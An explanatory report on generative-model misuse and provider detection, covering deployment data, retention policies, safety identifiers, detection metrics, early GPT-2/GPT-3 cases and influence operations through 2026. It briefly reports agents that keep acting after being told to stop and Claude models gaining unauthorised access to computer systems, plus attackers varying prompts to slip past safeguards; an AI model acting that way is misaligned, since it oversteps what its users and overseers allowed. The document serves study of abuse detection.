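# How generative models are misused and how providers detect abuse in deployment data

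## What a model provider can see and what it counts as misuse

Generative models are programs that produce text, code, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Most people reach the strongest models through a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs a model on its own servers and gives others access to it. Each provider publishes a usage policy that sets out what people may not do with its models, and misuse means any use that breaks this policy. Every prompt passes through the provider's servers, so use leaves records there of prompts, outputs, account details and tool calls, which are the steps at which a model searches the web, runs code or operates other software. These records, known as deployment data, are the main evidence of how people misuse models. Outsiders learn about them mostly through threat reports, in which a provider describes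 misuse it found and stopped.

How much a provider can learn from its records depends first of all on how a person reached the model.

### Routes to a model

A provider sees the most when people use its own chat application, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists prompts, uploaded files, the model's outputs and intermediate thinking steps, device identifiers, IP address, approximate location, and information from any services the user has connected. Google can tie all of this to one account if the user is signed in.

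Software developers more often use the API, which lets their own programs send text to the provider's model. The provider can then see the developer's account and billing details and the text that goes in and out, but not the rest of the program or what the developer does with the answer.

Many developers build products on the API, such as tutoring apps, customer service bots and coding assistants, and offer them to other people. Ten thousand people may use such a product, and all their requests reach the provider under the developer's one account. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) notes that "user" can mean either the developer or the person using the developer's application. Cloud companies also resell models. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored prompts and outputs stay in that cloud, according to Anthropic's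 *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Google requires customers to turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models.

Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads these open weights can run the model on their own machine, and the company then has no records of that use to examine and no account to close.

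### The person behind a developer's product

Suppose one user of a tutoring app starts asking about dangerous pathogens. Those requests arrive among thousands of homework questions, all under the developer's account, and the provider has no login or address to separate them by. It can refuse the individual requests, but it can stop the person only by acting against the developer, which cuts off every student too.

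OpenAI uses safety identifiers to tell a developer's end users apart. The developer takes something stable about each user, such as an email address, and hashes it. Hashing uses a mathematical function to turn the address into a string of characters that is always the same for that address but does not reveal it. The developer's software attaches the string to each request, so OpenAI can tell that forty requests came from one person without learning who the person is. For visitors who have not logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains.

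With the identifier, OpenAI can act against one person. It may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently has no way to lift the block. It lists suspicious activity in biology and chemistry as current grounds for blocking. Without the identifier, OpenAI acts against the developer's whole organisation. If the organisation's traffic is repeatedly classified as high-risk, it gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

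The identifier is useful but weak, because OpenAI recommends it without requiring it. A blocked person who signs up to the app again with a new email address gets a new string, so the block works only as well as the developer's registration checks. OpenAI advises developers to make people log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Anthropic also lets developers choose whether to pass on hashed IDs, according to *API Safeguards Tools*. Intermediaries can also make it harder for the provider to tell end users apart. Vercel, a hosting company whose gateway relays requests to several providers, passes an identifier on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if the developer supplies one, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. At OpenRouter, a similar service, requests without an identifier all reach the provider under a single identity for the account.

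### What providers keep, and for how long

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API, which may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a forbidden category. The table gives the default retention periods that providers stated in 2026. They come from the OpenAI and Google terms already mentioned, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and Google's *Additional usage policies*.

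| Product | Ordinary content | Special cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude applications (consumer) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats: up to 2 years; their classifier scores: up to 7 years |
| Gemini application | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats: 72 hours; chats that a person has reviewed: up to 3 years |
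| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content: up to 2 years; its classifier scores: up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | |

The special cases matter to investigators. If an operation on Anthropic's API is discovered four months after it ended, the company can probably read only the parts its automated systems had already flagged.

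What a provider can see also depends on contracts and court orders. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google logs a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and then for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Courts can require providers to retain more data. In a case involving the New York Times, OpenAI had to keep consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, an obligation that ended in September 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*.

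### Customers who withhold their text

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let another company store what they write. OpenAI offers approved business customers Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request and its staff cannot review them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It still has account and usage data, and it still runs automated checks on each request. The one exception, whatever the contract, is that OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

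These checks examine each interaction separately, so they can miss attacks made up of many prompts that each look unremarkable. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and outputs from the Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers them.

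Many customers in regulated industries found Anthropic's logging requirement hard to accept, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with that requirement. The customer stores the text, automated systems search related requests for patterns, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of what the systems find. Anthropic then announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud and sends flags to their staff for review. Until that system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention.

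Both announcements are partly sales material, and neither gives a figure for the misuse that retained data had revealed. OpenAI's terms also allow exceptions to its headline promise. After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model. It may then keep flagged content and have staff read it where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Otherwise, OpenAI may learn little more than that one of these customers' accounts produced an alert about, for example, hacking. Threat reports are therefore unlikely to include detailed case studies from such customers, however common misuse among them may be.

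### Messages, conversations, accounts and networks

The debate over retention is about how much data a provider must examine together to recognize misuse. Sometimes one message is enough. An uploaded image of child sexual abuse breaks the rules regardless of the rest of the conversation, and a scan of that upload alone can detect it.

Other misuse is visible only across a whole conversation. For example, a user might ask for a warm reply to a lonely stranger, then for a reason why the writer cannot meet in person, then for a tactful way to bring up money. Each request has innocent uses, but the sequence looks like a romance scam.

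A user can also spread misuse over separate conversations, so that a provider can detect it only by looking at the account as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes OpenAI's example of a set of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

Several accounts may belong to one operation. A group of spies might use one account to fix its code and another to translate stolen documents, and each account on its own could pass for a programmer's or a translator's. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can take this form, and that a provider must store data for some time to connect activity across accounts. The usual response is still to act against accounts, and Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team bans the ones involved in activity it has investigated.

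These levels are harder to tell apart when people use a model through a developer's product. If the developer sends no safety identifiers, thousands of unrelated users look like one very busy account, and a group working together is hard to distinguish from the product's other users.

### Misuse, crime and a model's own errors

Misuse means breaking a company's rules, so it overlaps with crime but is not the same thing. By 2022, OpenAI had seen people use its models to roleplay racist fantasies and to produce spam promoting dubious medical products. The roleplay is legal in many countries, and the spam may be too, depending on what the seller claimed. Conversely, a fraudster may ask a model only for a polite business letter. The crime then takes place where the provider cannot see it, and the provider's records show no breach of the rules.

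Models also cause harm that nobody asked for. They state falsehoods and produce biased or offensive text, which OpenAI treats as limitations of the technology rather than abuse by users. This distinction is harder to make for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI mentions a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic, which also separates misuse from "autonomous misbehavior", disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If a customer had ordered such an intrusion, it would have been misuse, but the list of tool calls might have looked much the same. Telling the two apart requires examining the instructions. Stolen passwords add another difficulty, because the account's owner is then a victim of the person misusing the model.

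### How to measure detection

Once a provider has decided what counts as misuse, it can test how well a detector finds it. An invented example is enough to define four common measures. In this example, a classifier examines 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

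Suppose a detector screens 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are misuse, and flags 80 of those along with 198 harmless ones. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are misuse, is 1%. Recall, the share of misuse that the detector flags, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags, is 2% (198 of 9,900). Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are misuse, is about 29% (80 of 278). Most of the flags are wrong, despite the low false positive rate, because harmless conversations far outnumber misuse.

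All four figures depend on the unit being counted. One person who sends 500 forbidden messages from one account adds 500 to a count of misuse by message but only one to a count by account, so base rates from two providers are not comparable if they use different units.

A provider can also measure precision more easily than recall. For precision, reviewers read the conversations the detector flagged and count the mistakes. Recall depends on the 20 conversations the detector missed, which are mixed in with 9,702 harmless ones. To estimate how many it missed, the provider has to review a sample of unflagged conversations, which it cannot do if it did not keep the text.

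## What developers feared and what early users did, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI had no deployment data when it first tried to predict how people might misuse a language model. Its staff relied on their own tests, outside experts and what they found on public forums. They paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. The company had been researching malicious uses of AI since 2018, and in February 2019 it held back GPT-2 because it feared such uses.

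### GPT-2 and its staged release

GPT-2 was trained on eight million web pages to continue any text it was given, and it could stay coherent for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version. It listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

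The announcement cited no case of anyone doing these things with a language model. Its evidence was the quality of GPT-2's writing, which was uneven. The model wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that month against hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

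OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019, so that people could study each one before the next appeared. Meanwhile, two of its research partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, tested whether GPT-2's news articles could fool readers. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate how a disinformation team might work, a person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger number, so GPT-2 alone would probably have done worse.

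In later tests at Cornell, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's text 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people could already download. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it, training it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism.

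When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no case of anyone doing it. Misuse would have been hard for OpenAI to detect, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, which sent no records back to the company. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with AI researchers, points out that OpenAI had to search the internet for traces of the model's use. A spammer who kept quiet online would have left few traces. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

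### The forecast for GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it, has a longer list of possible misuses. It adds the abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays, and pretexting, in which a swindler invents a story to win a victim's trust. All of these need people who can write well enough, so a model that writes well could make them easier and cheaper.

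The paper also considers who would do this. To learn about people with low or moderate skills, OpenAI's researchers monitored forums and chat groups where users discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They found plenty of talk about misusing language models after GPT-2 appeared in spring 2019, but fewer experiments and "no successful deployments" since then. The talk rose and fell with media coverage, which suggests curiosity more than planning. The researchers concluded that these people posed no immediate threat.

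Skilled and well-funded groups, many of them backed by states, do not usually discuss their operations openly, so the researchers asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no change in the relevant operations since GPT-2's release. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because it was still hard to control what the models wrote about.

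Unreliable output was another obstacle. If a social media bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, its operator has much less to write but still needs someone to read every post and catch the ones that would give the bot away. This limits how many posts the operation can put out. The researchers expected later models to be reliable enough to interest malicious groups, but did not say when.

This forecast was more cautious than the one from 2019, and it left open which kind of misuse would come first. A workshop in October 2020 also discussed this problem. The open questions in its report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), include whether to worry more about profit-driven people generating low-grade spam or states generating persuasive disinformation, and how the cost and skill required would compare with those of other ways to reach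 the same goals.

### Testing GPT-3 on disinformation

Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested what GPT-3 could do for a disinformation campaign and published the results in May 2021 as *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They modelled the campaign on the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US presidential election and relied on hundreds of people. OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-3, which they tried on six tasks.

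| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a different point of view | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the manner of QAnon | Imitated the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
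| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race, religion or similar traits | Credible within minutes when a person worked with it |
| Persuasion | Messages to change readers' views on a political issue | Changed some survey answers when people chose the messages |

The most striking result came from the survey, in which the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. This is good evidence that the messages could change opinions in a survey. It is much weaker evidence about a real campaign, where the messages would have to reach people who had not agreed to read them and compete with everything else those people saw.

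Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted Buchanan and colleagues' judgment that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency. They expected GPT-3 to help human operators write moderately good or very good messages in much larger numbers. They thought China and Russia could easily deploy such a model and could almost certainly train their own, though with more difficulty. They found it hard to know whether either country would choose to, so they called the future they described plausible but not inevitable.

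They also argued that GPT-3's text was too similar to human writing for anyone to rely on spotting it. They advised targeting the means of spreading the messages, above all fake accounts on social media. A company that only supplies the text can do little about those accounts.

### OpenAI's account of March 2022

OpenAI began giving selected developers access to GPT-3 through its API in June 2020. Because the requests ran on its own servers, OpenAI could see what people asked for. In March 2022 it reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors attempting to misuse GPT-3", and that their purposes ranged much more widely than disinformation.

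OpenAI gave two examples of misuse that had featured less prominently than influence operations in its early risk assessments: the spam promotions for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies described in the previous section. It wrote that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. Spam must belong to the second group, because it was on the 2019 list. Neither of OpenAI's earlier lists mentioned role-play.

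OpenAI also named erotic content among the material that violated its content policy and that its classifiers were built to detect. In a footnote on the weaknesses of academic tests of model safety, it objected that these tests did not cover some types of output it had found to be correlated with misuse, such as erotic content. It did not say how strong the correlation was, which misuse it meant, or whether the two appeared in the same conversation or only on the same account. Such a correlation can help investigators decide where to look first, but it does not show that any particular writer of erotica was doing something worse.

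OpenAI gave no breakdown of the "hundreds" of actors, so readers cannot tell how many, if any, were running influence operations. It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as an actor, which could be a developer, one person using a developer's product, or a group with several accounts. Without a definition, readers cannot calculate a base rate, even though OpenAI had said in November 2021 that tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3. The company wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents later in 2022.

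The account is still valuable because OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding about medical spam that contradicted its own expectations. It had helped make political manipulation the best-known danger of language models, and it had designed its rules and detection systems with that danger in mind.

### The limit on length

OpenAI also described how it had tested one of its predictions. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to write such articles would save these operations a great deal of work, so long texts were the output to worry about. It therefore limited the length of the text GPT-3 would produce.

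In a pilot study with a small number of customers, OpenAI found that limits on long-form generation had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short posts might be a greater risk than long texts, because they can amplify existing misleading content or make it look popular. An operation that already has a false article, for example, could ask a model for two hundred comments from apparently enthusiastic readers.

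OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and there are several possible reasons for the result. There were few customers, and they probably knew that OpenAI was watching them. If none of them wanted to deceive the public, longer outputs could hardly have led them to do so. A limit on the length of each answer also does not restrict how much a customer can generate in total. The study measured policy violations in general, so a change in a rare kind, such as disinformation, could easily have gone unnoticed.

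The pilot is therefore a good reason to stop relying on the limits, which inconvenienced honest customers and achieved little. It is weaker evidence for the claim about short posts. CSET's tests support that claim better, because GPT-3 did best at producing many short variations on a theme and needed more help with longer stories.

### AI Dungeon

The best-documented abuse of these years took place in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from a small Utah company called Latitude. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game started in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

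According to OpenAI, as Wired reported, a new monitoring system at the company revealed in April 2021 that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were typing words that led it to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI said it then asked Latitude to act immediately. But Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them.

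The two accounts disagree about who raised the alarm, and the available evidence does not show which is right. Latitude's claim about the policy is at least consistent with OpenAI's 2022 admission that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policies on the subject.

Latitude had little time to build a filter, and the filter worked badly. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that the game blocked one player, whose character was a mother, from hugging her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of stories that the filter should have caught. Latitude's staff also began to read flagged stories, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Many players had considered these stories private,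 and Latitude ended the practice in August 2021.

AI Dungeon acknowledges that some players lost their accounts over passages they did not write. The game sometimes produced forbidden content that players had not asked for because its models contained unsafe data. Members of the community discovered some of this data in the material Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. Players had noticed in the game's first months that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes. A classifier that scores a whole story cannot distinguish players who received such content unprompted from those who deliberately steered the game toward it. Telling them apart requires checking which words the player typed and which the model added.

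A player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words suggesting that they were sexually explicit. That percentage is not a rate of misuse, because Latitude allowed sexual stories about adults. Neither company published the number of stories or players involved in the abuse.

### Demonstrations and stunts

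Several other early cases became famous as warnings, but the people behind them were mostly trying to show what a model could do. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write about a thousand comments and sent them to a US government consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received. Weiss then told the officials so that they could disregard them. His submission came shortly before OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, and it was the kind of interference with government that the GPT-3 paper later warned about. It proved that the attack was possible, but not that anyone with something to gain from the consultation had tried it.

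Liam Porr, a Berkeley student, ran a similar demonstration with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Porr had no access to the API, so a doctoral student ran the prompts and sent back the results. For two weeks Porr published about one self-help article a day, choosing each from five to ten versions and hardly editing it. One article reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular among programmers. Shevlane reports that Porr chose to end the experiment and that OpenAI had not noticed it.

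It is hard to see how OpenAI could have noticed the deception, because a request for an article about overthinking is ordinary and the deception began only when Porr posted the answer on another company's website as human writing. OpenAI responded by explaining more clearly to developers which uses were appropriate. One employee told Shevlane that it was difficult to write terms that would let a researcher show GPT-3 to friends but forbid a provocative public performance with it.

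The motive in a third case is less clear. In the autumn of 2020, a Reddit account answered other users' questions for about a week, posting several paragraphs at a time, sometimes once a minute. Some answers dealt with serious subjects, including suicide. Philip Winston, a blogger, became suspicious of the speed and traced the text to Philosopher AI, a product that another developer had built on GPT-3. That developer then blocked the bot. The account's owner may have wanted to deceive people or just to see what would happen. The posting pattern that exposed the bot was visible to anyone on Reddit.

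In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J on years of posts from a section of the forum 4chan notorious for racism. He then had bots post thousands of the model's messages on 4chan without telling users. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads. Many researchers considered the stunt abuse, whatever Kilcher's intent. No API was involved, so no provider's monitoring could have detected the bots.

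### Why the forecasts and the cases differed

The forecasts and the later findings differ partly because they concerned different groups of people, though the developers may also have misjudged what people wanted to do. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about a model that anyone could download. Its 2022 findings came from a model that had been behind a waiting list, where staff vetted developers before they could start, as IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* describes. The list ended in November 2021. OpenAI also prohibited political applications and ones that posted to social media, and it had to approve an application before launch. An organisation planning an influence operation had good reasons to avoid these controls, and it could use GPT-2 or human writers instead. The shortage of political cases may mean that the restrictions worked.

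But they cannot have been a complete barrier, because Porr got around them with the help of one acquaintance. A researcher also told Shevlane that it would not be very hard to pose as someone studying fake news while secretly using the same access to run a fake news factory.

Profit probably explains the spam, since someone who sells a useless remedy earns more with every customer and can tell within days whether cheaper advertising text is worth its price. In early 2022, one dollar bought very roughly 10,000 words from the largest version of GPT-3. Text at that price would be useful to an influence operation too, but the threat analysts OpenAI consulted in 2020 doubted that models were enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of adopting them. The workshop had asked about spammers and states, and OpenAI's limited evidence suggests that the spammers came first.

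Money does not explain the racist role-play or the stories in AI Dungeon. The forecasts had mostly dealt with text meant to influence other people, which has to be convincing and which somebody has to distribute. Neither is necessary for a private fantasy. GPT-3's unreliability, which the 2020 paper considered an important obstacle, hardly matters here either. If one passage in a hundred is nonsense, the player deletes it and carries on, and no stranger sees the mistake. This kind of misuse was therefore practical with much weaker models than a convincing propaganda campaign would require.

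OpenAI's findings also depended on which kinds of misuse it was looking for. It had built a classifier for political text early on, partly to learn whether anyone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for a US presidential election. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so misuse could easily go unnoticed if there was no automated tool to detect it. An employee told Shevlane that OpenAI had been "ahead of the curve" on monitoring political content but "somewhat surprised" by AI Dungeon.

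OpenAI had looked for political cases from early on, which makes their shortage more informative. But a political classifier detects only the topic of a request, not whether someone who asks for a comment about an election will post it under many false names. The developers' early surprise about AI Dungeon is also limited as evidence, because players had been discussing the game's sexual scenes involving children on public forums since its first months, more than a year before OpenAI's new monitoring system detected them.

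## Political manipulation since 2023

In January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a forecast of how language models would change influence operations. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser and colleagues expected cheap text to attract more propagandists and propaganda-for-hire firms to become more important. They wrote that campaigns could grow larger, and that tactics that had been too expensive, such as conversing individually with many targets, could become practical. Propaganda might also become more persuasive, and harder to detect because operations would no longer need to paste the same message into hundreds of posts.

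Since 2023, providers have exposed dozens of covert influence operations that used their models. Commercial firms ran several of them. Most operations reached few real people, and those that found a wide audience usually reached it through a radio station, a news site or another outlet that already had one.

### The Breakout Scale

Providers usually use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation spread. Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The examples in the table follow an invented story that a city's tap water is poisoned.

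| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake accounts post the story on X, and only other fake accounts repeat it |
| Two | Several platforms without any breakout, or several communities on one platform | The operation also posts on Facebook and Telegram, but nobody else takes the story up |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout to real users | Parents' groups on Facebook and Telegram start sharing it |
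| Four | Beyond social media, into other media | A local radio station reports it |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or amplify it | A member of parliament repeats it |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The city shuts off the water |

A category describes the kinds of channels that carried a story. It is a poor measure of how many people saw the story and does not measure how many believed it. One politician's remark can move an operation to Category Five even if hardly anyone hears it, while a channel with 20,000 loyal readers may stay in Category Three.

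Companies also apply the scale differently. OpenAI normally assigns Category Two to an operation that posts on several platforms without real people picking up its content. Anthropic assigned Category Three to a fake news operation in Bangladesh because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. The scale's designer, Nimmo, is also one of its main users. He is now principal investigator at OpenAI and wrote its June 2026 report on Chinese operations, according to CyberScoop.

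### The first reports, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. A Russian network that OpenAI named Bad Grammar wrote political comments for Telegram, and the Chinese operation Spamouflage praised China and attacked its critics, according to The Decoder. The Israeli operation produced articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and invented biographies for fake accounts, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Some networks also used a model to write replies to their own posts so the posts would look popular.

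None of the five operations rose above Category Two. OpenAI found that one Iranian website, the International Union of Virtual Media, had accounts on three social networks with 10, 76 and 274 followers. Nimmo told Michigan Public that every operation had mixed AI text with other material, and that models had not solved the main problem of distribution. An operation can use a model to generate a thousand comments in an afternoon, but people still have to see them and trust whoever posted them.

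Later cases were similar. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts from an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write about both sides in the US presidential election. Most of its posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the network published long articles on five websites and posted short comments in English and Spanish from more than a dozen fake accounts on X. STORM-2035 came back in 2025 with accounts that posed as Latinos and praised Iran's military strength. According to OpenAI, a typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

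OpenAI was publishing more of these cases by then, but the operations' audiences had not grown to match. Six of the ten case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) dealt wholly or partly with influence operations. Another Iranian operation, which OpenAI examined in January 2025, ran an X account that followed 895 others and had 157 followers.

Fear of AI in politics peaked before the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed cases from that year that Wired had collected from around the world. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive voters. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Because the sample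 contains only cases that journalists noticed, it is better evidence of what AI content looked like than of how much there was.

### Six cases from 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations. The table covers four that it reported that year in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The ratings for the October cases come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The table's other two cases are among nine in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

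| Case and origin | What operators used the model for | Where the operation reached | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon", China | Comments and images blaming data centres for high electricity bills; code and work reports | Several social media platforms; little or no engagement | Two |
| Burke Institute, Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Five platforms, with few views; related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Three (lower end) |
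| "Dark Clark", Russia | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents and audio scripts | Peruvian and Polish press; a member of the European Parliament | Five |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors and writing comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; comments drew little attention | Four for the articles, Two for the comments |
| Central African radio, Russia | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
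| Malaysian election platform, Turkey | Voter targeting, software for fake accounts and rewritten news | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated "Data Center Bandwagon" and a companion campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", 1 and 2. OpenAI gave Category One to "Tech and Tariffs", so "Data Center Bandwagon" would be Category Two.

The people behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT to write as ordinary Americans, and fake accounts posted the results with links to genuine news about power prices. Many Americans were already complaining about data centres, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had shifted opinion. OpenAI has a stake in the issue because it is raising money to build data centres, but it did not claim that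 foreign propaganda was driving the opposition to them.

The Malaysian platform was far more elaborate, but its content spread no further. An Istanbul company sold access to it as a service. Anthropic found that the platform's developers had used Claude to combine census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies, so that messages could exploit local divisions over race, religion and royalty. The platform also included a fake news site and a control panel for its fake X accounts. A setting on the panel fixed how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Such views may impress a paying client even if no voter sees the content.

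A network that Anthropic traced to LKM, a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news websites, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The network supported different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and said it had disrupted it before it could build a real audience.

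Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written, and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site's list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and found others who had died before the institute existed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

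### Radio stations, editors and schools

The Central African operation did not need to build an audience because it used an established station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to an investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017, and it had been on the air since. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, gave Claude topics and talking points that favoured Russia and attacked France. Claude turned them into material for the station, and the operator told it to remove the usual signs of AI writing. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets also carried it, so the rating would have been the same if people had written the scripts.

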